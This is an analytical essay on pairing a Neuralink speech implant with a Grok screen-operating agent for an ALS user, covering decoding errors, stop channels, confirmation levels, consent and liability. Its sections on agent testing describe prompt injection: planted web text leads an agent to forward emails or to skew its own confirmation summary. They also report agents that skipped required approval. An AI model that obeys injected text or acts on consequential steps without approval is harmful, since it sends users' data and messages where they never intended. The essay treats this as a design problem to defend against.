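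The figures of a quarter and nine in ten are invented, but Harrell's records give some support for the 45%. His sentences averaged just under 11 words, and the decoder got 53.3% of them completely right on the first attempt, so about 47% contained an error. He rated strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. Even after his corrections, he marked nearly 8% of sentences as plain "incorrect".

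These records also affect how to interpret the 92% accuracy reported for Harrell's everyday use. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* explains that this is the share of sentences he rated at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself. It is not word accuracy, so the estimate that 43% of ten-word orders would be free of errors at "92% accuracy" does not apply to his everyday speech, which the 53.3% describes directly.

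If it takes five seconds to read an order and one to approve it, checking 100 orders takes ten minutes and prevents about ten wrong tasks, or one minute per wrong task prevented. That minute is worthwhile if it prevents an email to the wrong clinic, but not if it prevents opening the wrong YouTube video, which takes a few seconds to close.

The calculation assumes that the user keeps reading carefully. In this example, 89 of every 100 read-backs show no error that matters, and people who see that many harmless prompts start to approve them by habit. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, more than 5% of tasks would go wrong, and the user would still spend most of the ten minutes.

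A user can also improve accuracy by speaking more carefully. In copying tests, Harrell's decoder exceeded 99% word accuracy at about 31 words a minute when he tried to voice the words. When he only moved his face silently, which he found less tiring, it reached 96.5% at about 50 words a minute. At those rates, a ten-word order would take about 20 seconds to voice, with roughly a 90% chance that every word is decoded correctly, while the silent technique would take 12 seconds, with a 70% chance. The group measured the two techniques in separate sessions, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, a user who can do both might reserve the slower one for important orders.

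### Ways to stop it

A stop command, like any fixed command, is easier to decode than a free-form order. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* gives an example from the Davis group's direct-voice study. Listeners who wrote down what they heard had a median word error rate of about 44%, but they picked the right sentence out of six 94% of the time.

Stopping the agent quickly is harder. At 75 words a minute, saying "stop" takes 0.8 seconds, and a speech detector like the one in San Francisco would need another half-second to detect that the word had ended. If the system waits for six seconds of silence before closing an utterance, as the Davis system does, the delay is nearly seven seconds, long enough for an agent to click several times. A stop word therefore needs its own detector, which stops the agent as soon as it detects the word.

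A silent attempt to shout might also work as a stop signal, since most people would shout anyway if they saw the agent about to delete their photographs. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists a 2026 study in which software told mouthed, whispered, normal and loud attempts at speech apart with 94% accuracy in two people, though the study did not test shouting as a stop signal.

The Davis group measured how fast Harrell could select squares with his eyes and with his neural cursor. On a grid of 36 large squares, he achieved 2.59 bits per second with his eyes and 1.67 with the cursor. By the field's usual formula, that is about two seconds per correct choice by eye and three by cursor. With 196 small squares, the cursor was faster, at under three seconds per correct choice compared with between nine and ten by eye. A stop button operated by gaze should therefore be big, and it should always be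 in the same place.

| Channel | Time to stop | What it shares with the speech decoder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought word | 1.3 to 7 seconds, plus decoding | Everything | Fails when the decoder fails |
| Neural cursor | About 3 seconds on a large button | Implant and wireless link | Needs calibration every day |
| Eye gaze | About 2 seconds on a large button | Only the screen and computer | Drifts if the user or the monitor moves |
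| Remaining muscle and a switch | Depends on the person | Only the computer | ALS may take the movement away |
| Carer | Seconds, if in the room | Nothing | Must be watching, and must know what the user wanted |
| Time limit | Fixed in advance | Nothing | Stops good tasks as readily as bad ones |

The third column matters most. Harrell's cursor had its own decoder, which responded to imagined hand movements, so a wrong prediction from the speech system's language model would not have affected it. But both decoders used the same electrodes, so a fault there could have disabled both at once, possibly in the middle of a task. His eye tracker would have kept working, and he used gaze to start and stop cursor control and to press Escape. Recalibrating the tracker took less than 30 seconds, but he had to do it whenever he moved or the light changed.

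Every user should have at least one way to stop the agent that doesn't go through the implant. If Shock does press buttons by hand, a large physical switch would be his cheapest and best option, with gaze control set up to take over as his movement declines. A time limit should back up whatever he uses, because it stops the agent without anyone having to act.

The threshold for stopping should also be much looser than the one for waking, because a false stop only pauses a wanted task, while a false wake can start an unwanted one. The detector also has less time to make mistakes, since it needs to check for "stop" only while the agent is running. If the agent works for ten minutes a day and the detector wrongly stops it once every ten minutes, the user has to restart it once a day.

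The harness should enforce the stop, not the model. If the word "stop" goes to Grok as text, the model has to interpret it, and actions already in the queue may still go ahead. A harness can just block the next click. An agent on a remote computer should also halt by itself when it stops receiving a regular signal from the user's device, because a user whose connection drops can't reach it.

Stopping the agent can leave a job half done, for example with some files in the old folder and some in the new. The screen should then list what the agent completed, so the user can choose whether to finish the job or undo it.

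### Using the brain's reaction to a mistake

Researchers have spent more than two decades on a channel that, unlike those described so far, doesn't require the user to do anything. When people see a machine get something wrong, their brain activity changes in a recognisable way, and software can look for that change, called an error-related potential. In their review *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) distinguish two uses for these signals: correcting the machine's action immediately, or teaching the machine to do better next time.

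The first use helped in a spelling test with electrodes on the scalp. In Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, eleven people spelled while software checked for the reaction and cancelled letters that seemed wrong. The software classified the reactions with 89.1% accuracy on average, and people spelled 49% faster. The least accurate spellers gained most, which is encouraging for imagined speech.

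A speech implant may be able to pick up the user's reaction to an error without extra electrodes. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2025) reports error signals in the area that speech decoders already record from, found while a person was looking at decoded words. Software could identify the decoder's errors from these signals with up to 86% accuracy. The signals also differed depending on whether the wrong word differed from the intended one in sound or in meaning. If that holds up, the screen could show similar-sounding words after the first kind of error and a prompt to rephrase after the second.

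Software that detects decoding errors with 86% accuracy would still raise many false alarms. Suppose it is right 86% of the time about both correct and incorrect words, and the decoder gets 5.8% of words wrong. In 1,000 words, it would flag 50 of the 58 wrong ones and 132 correct ones, so about three in four flags would be false. At the same accuracy, checking whole orders would work better because a larger share of them contain an error. Out of 100 ten-word orders, it would flag 39 of the 45 with errors and only eight of the 55 without. The signal is therefore better suited to triggering a prompt such as "Check this order?" than to deleting words automatically.

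Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, suggest how a machine could act on a signal this uncertain. Four people with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor by thought, and a classifier could detect brain activity associated with the cursor drifting away from its target at least 80 milliseconds before the drift began. When the classifier flagged an error during live control, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% instead of stopping it, so the person could still see what was happening and steer back. Control improved, and the method also worked in a click-and-drag game without recalibration.

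An agent could similarly slow down after a flagged reaction. It would not cancel the task, but it would ask the user before taking the next step, even if it would normally have gone ahead.

There are two difficulties, timing and limited evidence. A cursor gives the user something to react to at every instant, and a wrong letter appears at a definite time. But an agent scrolls, opens windows and types for a minute or more, and the user may be looking away when it goes wrong. Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, noted that few researchers had studied these reactions while people were busy with another BCI task, especially one with continuous feedback. Gontier and colleagues have since shown that detecting them can work for cursors, but it has not been tested with agents.

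The other difficulty is more basic. A user who doesn't notice that "Thursday" has become "Tuesday" has no reaction to detect.

The electrodes' location also limits which brain signals a system can use. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* reports error responses that begin in the anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex. In epilepsy patients, a system that used these responses in real time needed less manual correction. But an implant in the speech motor cortex does not record from the insula, and few people would accept another operation just to improve error correction.

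### Telling four failures apart

A user who sees the agent do something odd needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. Repeating the command more clearly helps if the decoder decoded it incorrectly, but not if the agent is acting on misleading content from a web page.

| Failure | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard order | The decoder writes "Tuesday" | The text on the screen is not what the user meant to say | Correct the word |
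| Misunderstood task | The agent picks the dentist, but the user meant the ALS clinic | The text is right and the plan is wrong | Add the missing detail |
| Wrong action | The plan names the right clinic, but the agent clicks the address below it | Order and plan are right, and one step doesn't match | Stop, undo, retry |
| Prompt injection | The agent starts forwarding old emails to a stranger | A step has no connection with the order, usually just after the agent has read a page or message | Stop, and don't retry on that page |

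Prompt injection is text in a web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. It can be hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding, since both produce steps the user didn't expect. The user can tell them apart more easily by checking whether their own instruction could have led to the step. An agent could reasonably take "clinic" to mean a dentist, but nothing in the user's instruction could lead it to forward old emails.

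The agent's software should log the decoded command, the plan and each action in sequence. A relative or an engineer can then usually find the first step that went wrong.

### How other agents have done in tests

Agents make mistakes even when the order is decoded perfectly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early trial of a browser agent on 100 everyday tasks with the safeguards switched off. The agent made 13 mistakes that would have been at least a nuisance, and five of them were serious or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date. Newer agents are more capable, so the rate has probably fallen. But any mistakes the agent makes add to the decoder's errors, and reading the order back to the user doesn't catch them.

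OpenAI then trained the agent to ask the user before taking consequential actions. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. That is a good score, but the agent still sometimes went ahead without asking. This is a reason to put the check in the harness, the software that runs the model, which can block every "send" and "pay" until the user approves, whether or not the model asks.

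The same document gives results for prompt injection. Across 31 scenarios, the planted instructions worked 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% with the finished model. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports 23.6% without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them, over 123 test cases. By November 2025 the rate was about 1% for a newer model, though on a different test, in which the attacker kept adapting. Anthropic still considered that a meaningful risk.

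xAI's model card for Grok 4 (2025) gives an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar jobs through structured requests. That rate is low, but Grok 4 is several versions old, and the test did not involve operating a screen as Shock's agent does. Neuralink or SpaceXAI would have to test the version in use, with the permissions it has on a participant's computer.

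A 1% success rate for attackers is also worse than a 1% rate of random mistakes. Most random mistakes do little damage, but an attacker targets money or passwords and can put a trick that works on thousands of web pages.

Prompt injection can also undermine the confirmation step. If the agent writes its own summary of its next action, a planted instruction may influence that summary, and the user could then approve "Reply to clinic" while the message goes elsewhere. The harness should build the confirmation from the action itself, showing the real address, amount and text.

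### How often should the agent interrupt?

One argument for interrupting the user rarely is that an agent can carry out many operations from one decoded sentence, and each confirmation reduces the time this saves. If the agent asked for approval before every step of a 20-step task, and each approval took six seconds, the user would spend two minutes on approvals, as long as it would take to do the task with 40 cursor actions.

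Fatigue makes this worse. The Davis group found that it was one factor in the decoder's accuracy on Harrell's sentences, though they did not measure his tiredness systematically. Frequent questions could tire a user enough to cause more decoding errors in the answers, which would then lead to more questions.

Correcting a mistake takes more effort for a BCI user than for other people. If the agent sends the wrong email to a clinic, the user has to give another order to send a correction, and that order can also go wrong. Gontier and colleagues cite surveys in which people with motor impairments rank accuracy above a device's other qualities, which suggests that many would accept a slower agent if it were more reliable. An able-bodied office worker's irritation with confirmation prompts is therefore a poor guide to what these users want.

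The two sides disagree less once the checks are placed where mistakes matter most. In the clinic task, the agent opens the mail program, searches for an address and types a draft, all of which the user can reverse or ignore. Only sending the email is hard to undo. Checking the instruction and plan, and then the finished email, would take perhaps 15 seconds and cover everything except the last click. Fifteen more confirmations would add very little safety and would probably make the user less attentive to the one that matters most.

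Neuralink could put this into practice with a scheme that sets the level of checking by the type of action:

| Level | Actions | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look | Open a page, search, play a video, read a message aloud | Act at once and show the order on the screen |
| 2. Reversible change | Write a draft, move a file, add a private calendar entry | Act, report what it did and keep an undo button available |
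| 3. Affects others or is hard to undo | Send a message, change an appointment, delete, post | Show the exact content and recipient, wait for approval, then hold the action for a few minutes where possible |
| 4. High stakes | Pay, share a password or medical record, sign, order medication | Ask for approval through a channel other than the speech decoder, within limits set beforehand |
| 5. Off limits | Change these permissions, switch off the log or the stop button | Refuse, and leave it to the user and a helper to do by hand |

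The level has to be set for each action, not for the order that started it. "Find out when the pharmacy closes" is a level 1 order, but if a page the agent opens leads it to try to send a message, the harness should still stop it, because sending a message is a level 3 action. This is the scheme's best protection against prompt injection, since it works even when the model has been fooled.

Only level 4 requires a second channel, because an error in the speech decoder could otherwise produce both the payment order and the "yes" that approves it. For Harrell, that would mean looking at a large button for up to a second. A user with no other channel could ask a carer to press the button under rules agreed in advance, though who is legally responsible for the payment is a separate question. Calls for help should bypass all five levels and run as a fixed command.

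The user should be able to move actions between levels. Someone who writes to his wife 30 times a day may want messages to her at level 2, and accept that a few will come out strange. New users could start with every action one level stricter and relax the settings as the log fills up. If someone has approved 200 messages to the same person without changing any, he probably doesn't need the approval prompt for them, but he still does if he has changed 20.

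## Consent and responsibility for what the agent does

A user who approves the finished email to the clinic has agreed to send that email. His approval doesn't show that he also agreed to let a second company's AI see his screen. The consent he gave before brain surgery is separate from both.

| Agreement to | What he must understand | How he gives it | How he withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The implant and the study | Infection, bleeding, device failure, loss of signal, the limited promise of personal benefit, what happens to the implant afterwards | Discussion with the study doctor, then a signature or its equivalent | He tells the study team, then decides separately whether to keep the device |
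| The AI agent | Which company runs it, which accounts it can open, what it guesses at, how it may change | A separate yes, after trying it on dummy accounts | He turns the agent off, and speech and dictation keep working |
| Each task | What the agent will do, to whom, and whether he can undo it | His order, plus approval of any risky step | He stops the agent or doesn't approve |

The accounts of the October session don't describe how Shock agreed to use the agent. He received his implant more than eight months before the engineers connected Grok. A consent form for a speech study could have mentioned AI agents in general, but it could hardly have described one that didn't exist yet.

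People agree to the implant for mixed reasons. Vance reports that Noland Arbaugh wanted to help science and liked the idea of becoming a cyborg, though he worried mainly that a bad outcome would hurt his mother. Wanting these things is respectable, but an enthusiastic participant may mistake an early feasibility study for treatment. The study doctor can check by asking participants to explain, in their own words, what the study might fail to do for them. Michigan Public reports that the threads of Arbaugh's implant pulled back, so his case is now an example of what can go wrong.

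Neuralink should ask users to renew their consent when the agent gains access to something new or behaves differently in tests. It should not ask with every new version of Grok, because versions come out so often that users would soon click through the forms without reading them.

The wake phrase is weak evidence that the user agreed to a particular task, because the agent can wake by mistake. It's good enough for opening a video, but before the agent sends a message, the user has to approve the message itself.

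### Agreeing through the decoder

Shock consented to surgery before he had the implant, so that consent can't have depended on its decoder. His consent to the agent may have depended on it, as may later decisions about his care.

*Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* (Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard test of capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. The person must understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and the likely consequences, reason about them and communicate a choice. A decoder helps only with communication, but a doctor judges the other three abilities largely from what the person says. The doctor could therefore underestimate a person's capacity if the decoder works badly, or overestimate it if a strong language model makes confused replies coherent.

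This makes speech BCIs an awkward tool for consent. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* that researchers have proposed using them to assess or restore the capacity to consent, but that the language model's contribution to the words can cast doubt on the consent. For example, omitting the word "not" would turn a refusal into permission.

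Retreating to yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem. Chandler and colleagues cite Bernat's view that such answers are inadequate for decisions like ending life support, which need detailed and repeated discussion. A speech decoder allows that discussion, so the sensible course is to use it and check the result:

1. The doctor explains the choice, and the user asks questions of his own.
2. The user restates the choice in his own words, with the decoder's doubtful words marked.
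3. The doctor asks the question both ways round: "Do you want the agent to read your email?" and "Should the agent stay out of your email?" A real preference gives one yes and one no. A decoder that favours "yes" gives two.
4. The user confirms by a channel that bypasses the implant, such as gaze or a button.
5. For anything hard to reverse, they repeat the conversation on another day.

Chandler and colleagues warn of a parallel with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand as it points to letters. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association opposes the technique because the helper may be influencing the messages, and it has led to unreliable accusations of abuse. A predictive language model could also influence messages, and an observer couldn't see it happening. One check is to ask the user for a fact the doctor can verify but a language model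 would be unlikely to guess, such as the name of a childhood pet.

Chandler and colleagues, who write mainly about Canadian law, say it is still unclear whether courts will accept consent given through decoded imagined speech. The question also matters to doctors, because a doctor who operates without valid consent may have committed a crime. A defence of honest mistake typically requires the doctor to have taken reasonable steps to verify the consent. A written record of the five steps would help to show that the doctor took them.

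### When thinking or other channels change

ALS can affect thinking as well as movement. By commonly cited estimates, up to half of people with the disease have some change in thinking or behaviour, and 10% to 15% develop frontotemporal dementia, which can damage judgement, motivation and language while leaving memory fairly intact. These changes are more common in the later stages. Nothing published suggests that Shock has any of them.

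A diagnosis of this kind doesn't determine whether someone can consent. Capacity depends on the decision, so a person may be able to choose a video but not to weigh the risks of giving an agent his bank password. Chandler and colleagues also warn against mistaking difficulty in communicating for difficulty in choosing.

Grok's help could hide a decline in the user's thinking. If his orders become vaguer and Grok keeps turning them into sensible emails, his family may not see any change. Clinicians should test his thinking at the start and at regular intervals, with the agent off and the decoder using as little help from the language model as it can work with. They also need tests that don't depend on fast speech or working hands, or they will mistake paralysis for confusion.

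Meanwhile, the other channels may be disappearing. According to van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, eye tracking fails many people in late ALS because the head moves, the eye muscles weaken or tire, or baclofen, a drug for muscle stiffness, widens the pupils, as it can. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a person who used an implant for seven years. The implant supplemented eye tracking at first but was the only channel left by the end, so nobody could have used gaze to confirm what it produced.

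The user should settle the hardest questions while he still has two working ways to communicate: which accounts the agent may never touch, who may switch it off, and what should happen if he can no longer confirm an order. A video of his answers would be useful later, but it shouldn't bind him. Zhao and Lin argue in *Consent in flux* (2026) that an earlier statement shouldn't automatically override the present wishes of a person who still has capacity and now knows what living with the device is like.

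The Davis group's 2024 paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, notes that losing the ability to communicate often determines whether a person with advanced ALS continues life-sustaining care. Someone who accepts a ventilator because they expect to keep talking through an implant needs to know how long anyone has promised to keep it working.

### Other people in the room

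The engineers lived and ate with Shock during the October session, 凤凰网 reports. This surely helped them build what he wanted, but it also made refusal harder, since few people would decline to try a feature that a house guest had stayed up all night to finish. Shock may have been delighted with all of it, but someone from outside the company should have asked him about the agent without the engineers present, and should ask again now that they have gone home.

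Because they were present, we also don't know how well he manages alone. Independent use is possible with a speech BCI. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Davis participant used his for two years without needing researchers there, and that he works full time. There is no comparable record for an implant connected to an agent.

Another risk is abuse by carers. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey of 40 adults who used communication aids, in which 45% reported having experienced crime or abuse. The victims usually knew the perpetrator, who was most often a member of professional staff. The sample is small, and most respondents also had physical disabilities that may explain part of the rate, but the finding is still reason enough not to give one carer sole control of the off switch, the agent's permissions and the approval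 button. A user also needs a way to report a carer without that carer's help, and an agent that can send a private email might be the best one available.

### Bradford Smith's replies

In spring 2025, Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, invited questions on X. He said he was typing with his brain and would answer at least all verified users. Futurism reports that he used Grok to draft responses and took responsibility for the content.

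The original MIT Technology Review article quoted Eran Klein, a neurologist and ethicist at the University of Washington, who said that AI can make communication through an implant much faster but somewhat less accurate. Even a draft with no wrong words can be inaccurate if it sounds warmer, blunter or more certain than the person intended.

Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, offer a test for whether a user owns the output, regardless of who composed the words. He owns it if, on reflection and knowing that software helped to shape it, he would endorse it as fitting his lasting values, desires and beliefs, or could give other reasons for standing by it. By this test, Smith's claim that a reply drafted by Grok is his own is sound, because he supplied some text, read the result and chose to send it, as a politician does with a speechwriter's draft.

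The test can be too easy to pass, though. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who sees something close to what they meant and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Smith could check himself by answering ten questions without Grok, then comparing his answers with Grok's drafts. If the drafts are consistently milder than his own answers, he will have found a pattern that proofreading would not have shown him.

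Some listeners will reasonably want more than the user's endorsement of an AI draft. Such a draft might be acceptable for a post on X but not as court testimony. Chandler and colleagues describe an Arkansas case in which a woman with cerebral palsy testified through a speech device. The court excluded phrases stored in advance but accepted her answers to yes-or-no questions, and the conviction was upheld on appeal.

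Unlike Smith, Shock may not see what the agent writes before it sends the message. How much this matters depends on the task. Maslen and Rainey argue that choosing the goal matters most when someone uses a robotic arm, but that with speech, the user also needs control over how the words come out. Opening YouTube is like reaching for a cup with the arm, but a message to Cheryl is speech even if an agent types it, so Shock needs control over the wording as well as the goal.

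### Restoring choice or replacing it

The case for letting a disabled person delegate writing to an agent starts from equality. Executives have assistants answer their letters, and millions of people let software finish their sentences, yet nobody asks them to prove that they thought of each word themselves. Demanding that proof only from a man who can't move treats his disability as a reason to distrust him. An agent can also be a form of support that helps disabled people exercise their legal capacity. Chandler and colleagues point out that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people equal legal capacity and obliges states to provide access to the support they need to exercise it.

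On this view, people are independent if they decide what happens in their lives, even if someone or something else does the work. Describing his life before the implant, Arbaugh told Vance, "I just draw in resources" and "give nothing out". When an agent does a job, a mother or wife doesn't have to do it or know about it. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026), on a BCI that combines speech with a cursor, connects computer access to work, entertainment and social life. A user who spends his strength on clicks has less left for all three. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and brain implants, argues that withholding such a system from somebody it could plausibly help isn't ethically neutral, because many people describe life without communication as imprisonment.

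Ethicists who worry about delegation reply that the executive can overrule the assistant in his own voice, while a person who communicates only through software has to object through software too. Maslen and Rainey observe that people often begin a sentence with only a vague intention and find out what they think by saying it. If a model supplies a finished paragraph, they skip that part of the thinking. A user who then hears the paragraph in his own cloned voice may come to believe that it was his view all along, and nobody else can tell whether it was.

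The device can also shape what its user tries to say. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* treats using such a system as a skill that people learn by adapting to its particular errors and limits. A skilled user may say "doctor" instead of "neurologist" because the system decodes it more reliably. He may likewise give Grok the kinds of orders it handles well, and gradually stop wanting to give other kinds. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* supports implants but warns that people who defer to algorithms may lose trust in themselves.

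Klein, Kinsella and colleagues, in *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, collected 15 interviews and 51 online surveys from people with neurodegenerative diseases, who may one day need these systems. Respondents cared about privacy and expected a language model with their own words and phrases to affect their identity. They thought it could help or harm their relationships. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the answers show what people want from a system but not how they would behave after a year of using one.

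Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to reject a draft. Approving one might take a second or two, while repeating and checking a ten-word order takes about 13 seconds. Because of that difference, a tired user will accept drafts that he would have rejected with a keyboard. The equality argument is a good reason to let Shock have an agent without first proving that he deserves one, and to make rejecting a draft as easy for him as it is for everybody else. Neuralink has not shown that it can make rejection that easy.

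### Whether it feels like the user's own act

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's body and the outside world. *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* (Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert, 2024) uses "user agency" to mean how well the system's performance reflects what the user intended. A user could feel strongly in control even when the system gets their intention wrong.

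Interviews suggest that users' feeling of having caused an outcome depends heavily on the result. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, a study of nine users, mental effort alone wasn't enough to produce that feeling. The output also had to match what they had in mind. Zhao and Lin quote a participant who, after training with a robotic arm, went from saying that she moved the arm to saying "I moved my arm".

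People feel less control when the system works badly or its workings are unclear. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven participants felt only partial or low control, and they attributed some of the control to the computer. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) lists features of these interfaces that might weaken a user's sense of agency: less control, more mental fatigue and no sensation from a moving body.

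Zhao and Lin report that users tended to blame themselves for errors, and quote one who got cross with himself for not concentrating. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, a journal editorial, however, reports that users tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions. Both can be true, since a person can be annoyed at his own poor performance and still not accept that he should pay for the damage.

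None of these studies tested an implant connected to an AI agent, and most of the tasks involved moving something. If the pattern carries over, the agent's actions will feel like Shock's own when they match what he had in mind, but also when the agent writes to the wrong clinic and he doesn't notice. His sense of control would then be a poor safety check. Researchers could measure the problem using dummy accounts. With his prior agreement, they would secretly change one detail in some of the agent's results, such as a time or a recipient, and count how often he accepted the changed version as what he had asked for.

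### A message he never meant to send

Suppose a user silently says, "Hey Neuralink, tell Dan I can't lend him the money." The decoder reads "can't" as "can". The agent finds an old email in which Dan asked for $2,000, writes "Happy to lend you the $2,000" and sends it. Dan puts down a deposit on a car, which he loses when the user explains the mistake.

| Party | What it controlled | What would count against it |
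|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to use the agent for this, and whether to read what it showed him | He saw the mistake and let it go, or switched off a check that he knew he needed |
| Neuralink | The decoder, the wake phrase and, most likely, the agent's permissions | It knew the error rate and let the agent send without approval |
| xAI | The model, its training and its warnings to customers | The model added a sum that nobody had mentioned in the order |
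| Study investigator | Who took part, their training and the response to earlier errors | Similar mistakes had happened before, and the trial carried on unchanged |

*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review, describes a disagreement among scholars. Some would hold the user responsible, as the law might hold a driver responsible for a car or an owner for a dog, while others would treat an unintended act as a flaw in the device. In one survey, most BCI researchers held users responsible for the actions and messages they produced with a device. The editorial reports strong support for a similar view in a German survey.

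The car comparison fits badly here because the user may never have seen the message, whereas a driver can see the road and has passed a test on a machine whose faults engineers know well. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* adds that a self-driving car is also a poor model, because a BCI works only when the user deliberately controls his brain activity. In this case the user did give an order, but not for this message.

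Negligence depends on whether a person took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Chandler and colleagues think that someone with no other way to communicate will often be acting reasonably when he uses an imperfect device. They also suggest that a court is more likely to see a message as deliberate if the user selected many words or phrases to build it. An agent undermines that inference, because it can take 20 careful-looking steps based on one wrongly decoded word.

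Maslen and Rainey's distinction helps divide the blame. If the user knew that the decoder sometimes dropped a negative, and he sent the order without checking it, he may bear some responsibility for the message going out, but he isn't to blame for its content, a promise he never made and doesn't endorse.

Dan may not care about the distinction. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract for a person who never reviewed what it did. Whether this email is a binding promise would depend on other rules, including those about what Dan gave in return and whether he reasonably relied on it. The literature discussed here includes no court decision on an agent connected to a brain implant, so it is uncertain how a court would rule.

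On these facts, Neuralink should bear most of the loss. It was in the best position to know how often the decoder made mistakes, and an approval step would probably have stopped the message. xAI should bear a share because Grok invented the offer of a specific sum. If the user had seen "I can lend you the $2,000" and approved it, his own share would grow, though a long day of approving actions would partly excuse him. The investigator's share depends on what the earlier logs showed.

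The companies and the participant shouldn't leave it to a lawsuit to decide who is responsible for losses the agent causes. Before the agent uses a real account, Neuralink could promise in writing to cover losses from decoding and agent errors, then agree with xAI afterwards on how to divide the cost. FDA rules forbid a study's consent form from making participants give up claims for negligence, so the form can't simply shift the risk to them.

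Proving any of this requires a log, which can also be used against the user. Chandler and colleagues describe an Ohio arson case in which police obtained a man's pacemaker data with a warrant, and a cardiologist used it to dispute his account of escaping the fire. Participants should know before they start who can read their log, which privacy law only partly determines.

### One owner for the implant and the agent

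Musk's control of both companies is a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves well. Neuralink has a business reason to choose Grok whether or not it suits the participant best, and less reason than an outsider to publicise Grok's faults. After an accident such as the false promise to Dan, two unrelated companies would each have a motive to prove that the other caused it, and the evidence would probably come out. Because Musk controls both companies, they may instead prefer to call it user error.

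Single ownership of the implant and the agent has advantages. Engineers can fix a fault that involves both without months of negotiation, and the user has one place to complain. But a single owner isn't necessary, as Synchron's link with OpenAI shows, though a commercial partnership can also lead a company to favor its partner.

This conflict is worse than an ordinary tie-in between products because a participant who depends on Neuralink for his voice may hesitate to refuse Grok or criticise it in public. The ethics board could require that someone independent seek his consent to the agent, that Neuralink guarantee in writing that refusing won't affect his speech support, and that the companies disclose any payment or data passing between them. It should also ask to see how Grok performed against at least one rival on the participant's own tasks. If nobody ran that comparison, Neuralink did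 not choose Grok on evidence that it worked better for him.

### When the study ends

FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists VOICE as running from 3 October 2025 to 31 October 2028, with results due a year later. Neuralink has not said publicly what support participants will get after the trial ends. Shock would have had his implant for less than three years at that point. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used a brain-computer interface at home for about seven years.

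Zhao and Lin argue that a participant should be able to withdraw from a study and keep the implant, with continuing support. They cite Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. It was removed against her wishes, and she described losing "a part of me". Their argument rests on a small number of cases, and they don't claim that every user becomes this attached. But losing a speech implant would be terrible for someone with no other way to talk, even if it had never felt like part of them.

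Pricing can also encourage the removal of implants. Zhao and Lin note that the Chinese province of Hubei has listed a price of 3,139 yuan for taking out an invasive BCI, and warn that removal may become the default without a matching arrangement for keeping one.

Permission to keep the implant is of little use if nobody maintains it. The decoder needs retraining as brain signals change, Bloom needs updates for new versions of iOS, and hardware breaks. Another company's agent could replace Grok, but only Neuralink or someone with its files can maintain the decoder.

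Before surgery, a participant should therefore ask for written terms that state how many years of support he will get, who pays for repairs or removal, and what happens if the company drops the product or goes bankrupt. He should also ask for a copy of his synthetic voice that works in other software. If the implant fails, he could still use that voice with an eye tracker, as long as he can control his eyes well enough.

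## Brain data and the rules that apply

Neuralink holds the recordings used to train the decoder. Shock's setup also produces decoded text, screen contents, agent logs, voice recordings and call audio, and other companies could hold some of these.

### From the implant to the phone call

The N1 can't transmit everything it picks up. In a public challenge for programmers in 2024, Neuralink said the implant produces about 200 megabits of data a second but can wirelessly transmit only about one megabit a second, so the phone or computer receives a heavily compressed version of the signal. Neuralink needs stored recordings to train the decoder, so it almost certainly keeps some. It has not disclosed whether it also keeps what the implant picks up between sentences, which matters more now that the speech detector monitors the signal constantly.

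Decoded text at 75 words a minute comes to about 60 bits a second, less than a ten-thousandth of the data that leaves the implant. Grok can do its job with that text and a view of the screen, so Neuralink need not pass it brain recordings, and nothing published suggests that Neuralink does. If Neuralink also sent the decoder's scores for doubtful words, Grok would receive slightly more information derived from the brain.

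The user's screen may reveal more than the command does. If the command is "Move my appointment", a screenshot of the inbox could show a diagnosis, a bank balance and messages from people who never agreed to share anything with an AI company.

| Data | Who could hold it | What Neuralink has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signals | Shock's devices, Neuralink, perhaps the study hospital | How long it keeps them, and whether it records between sentences |
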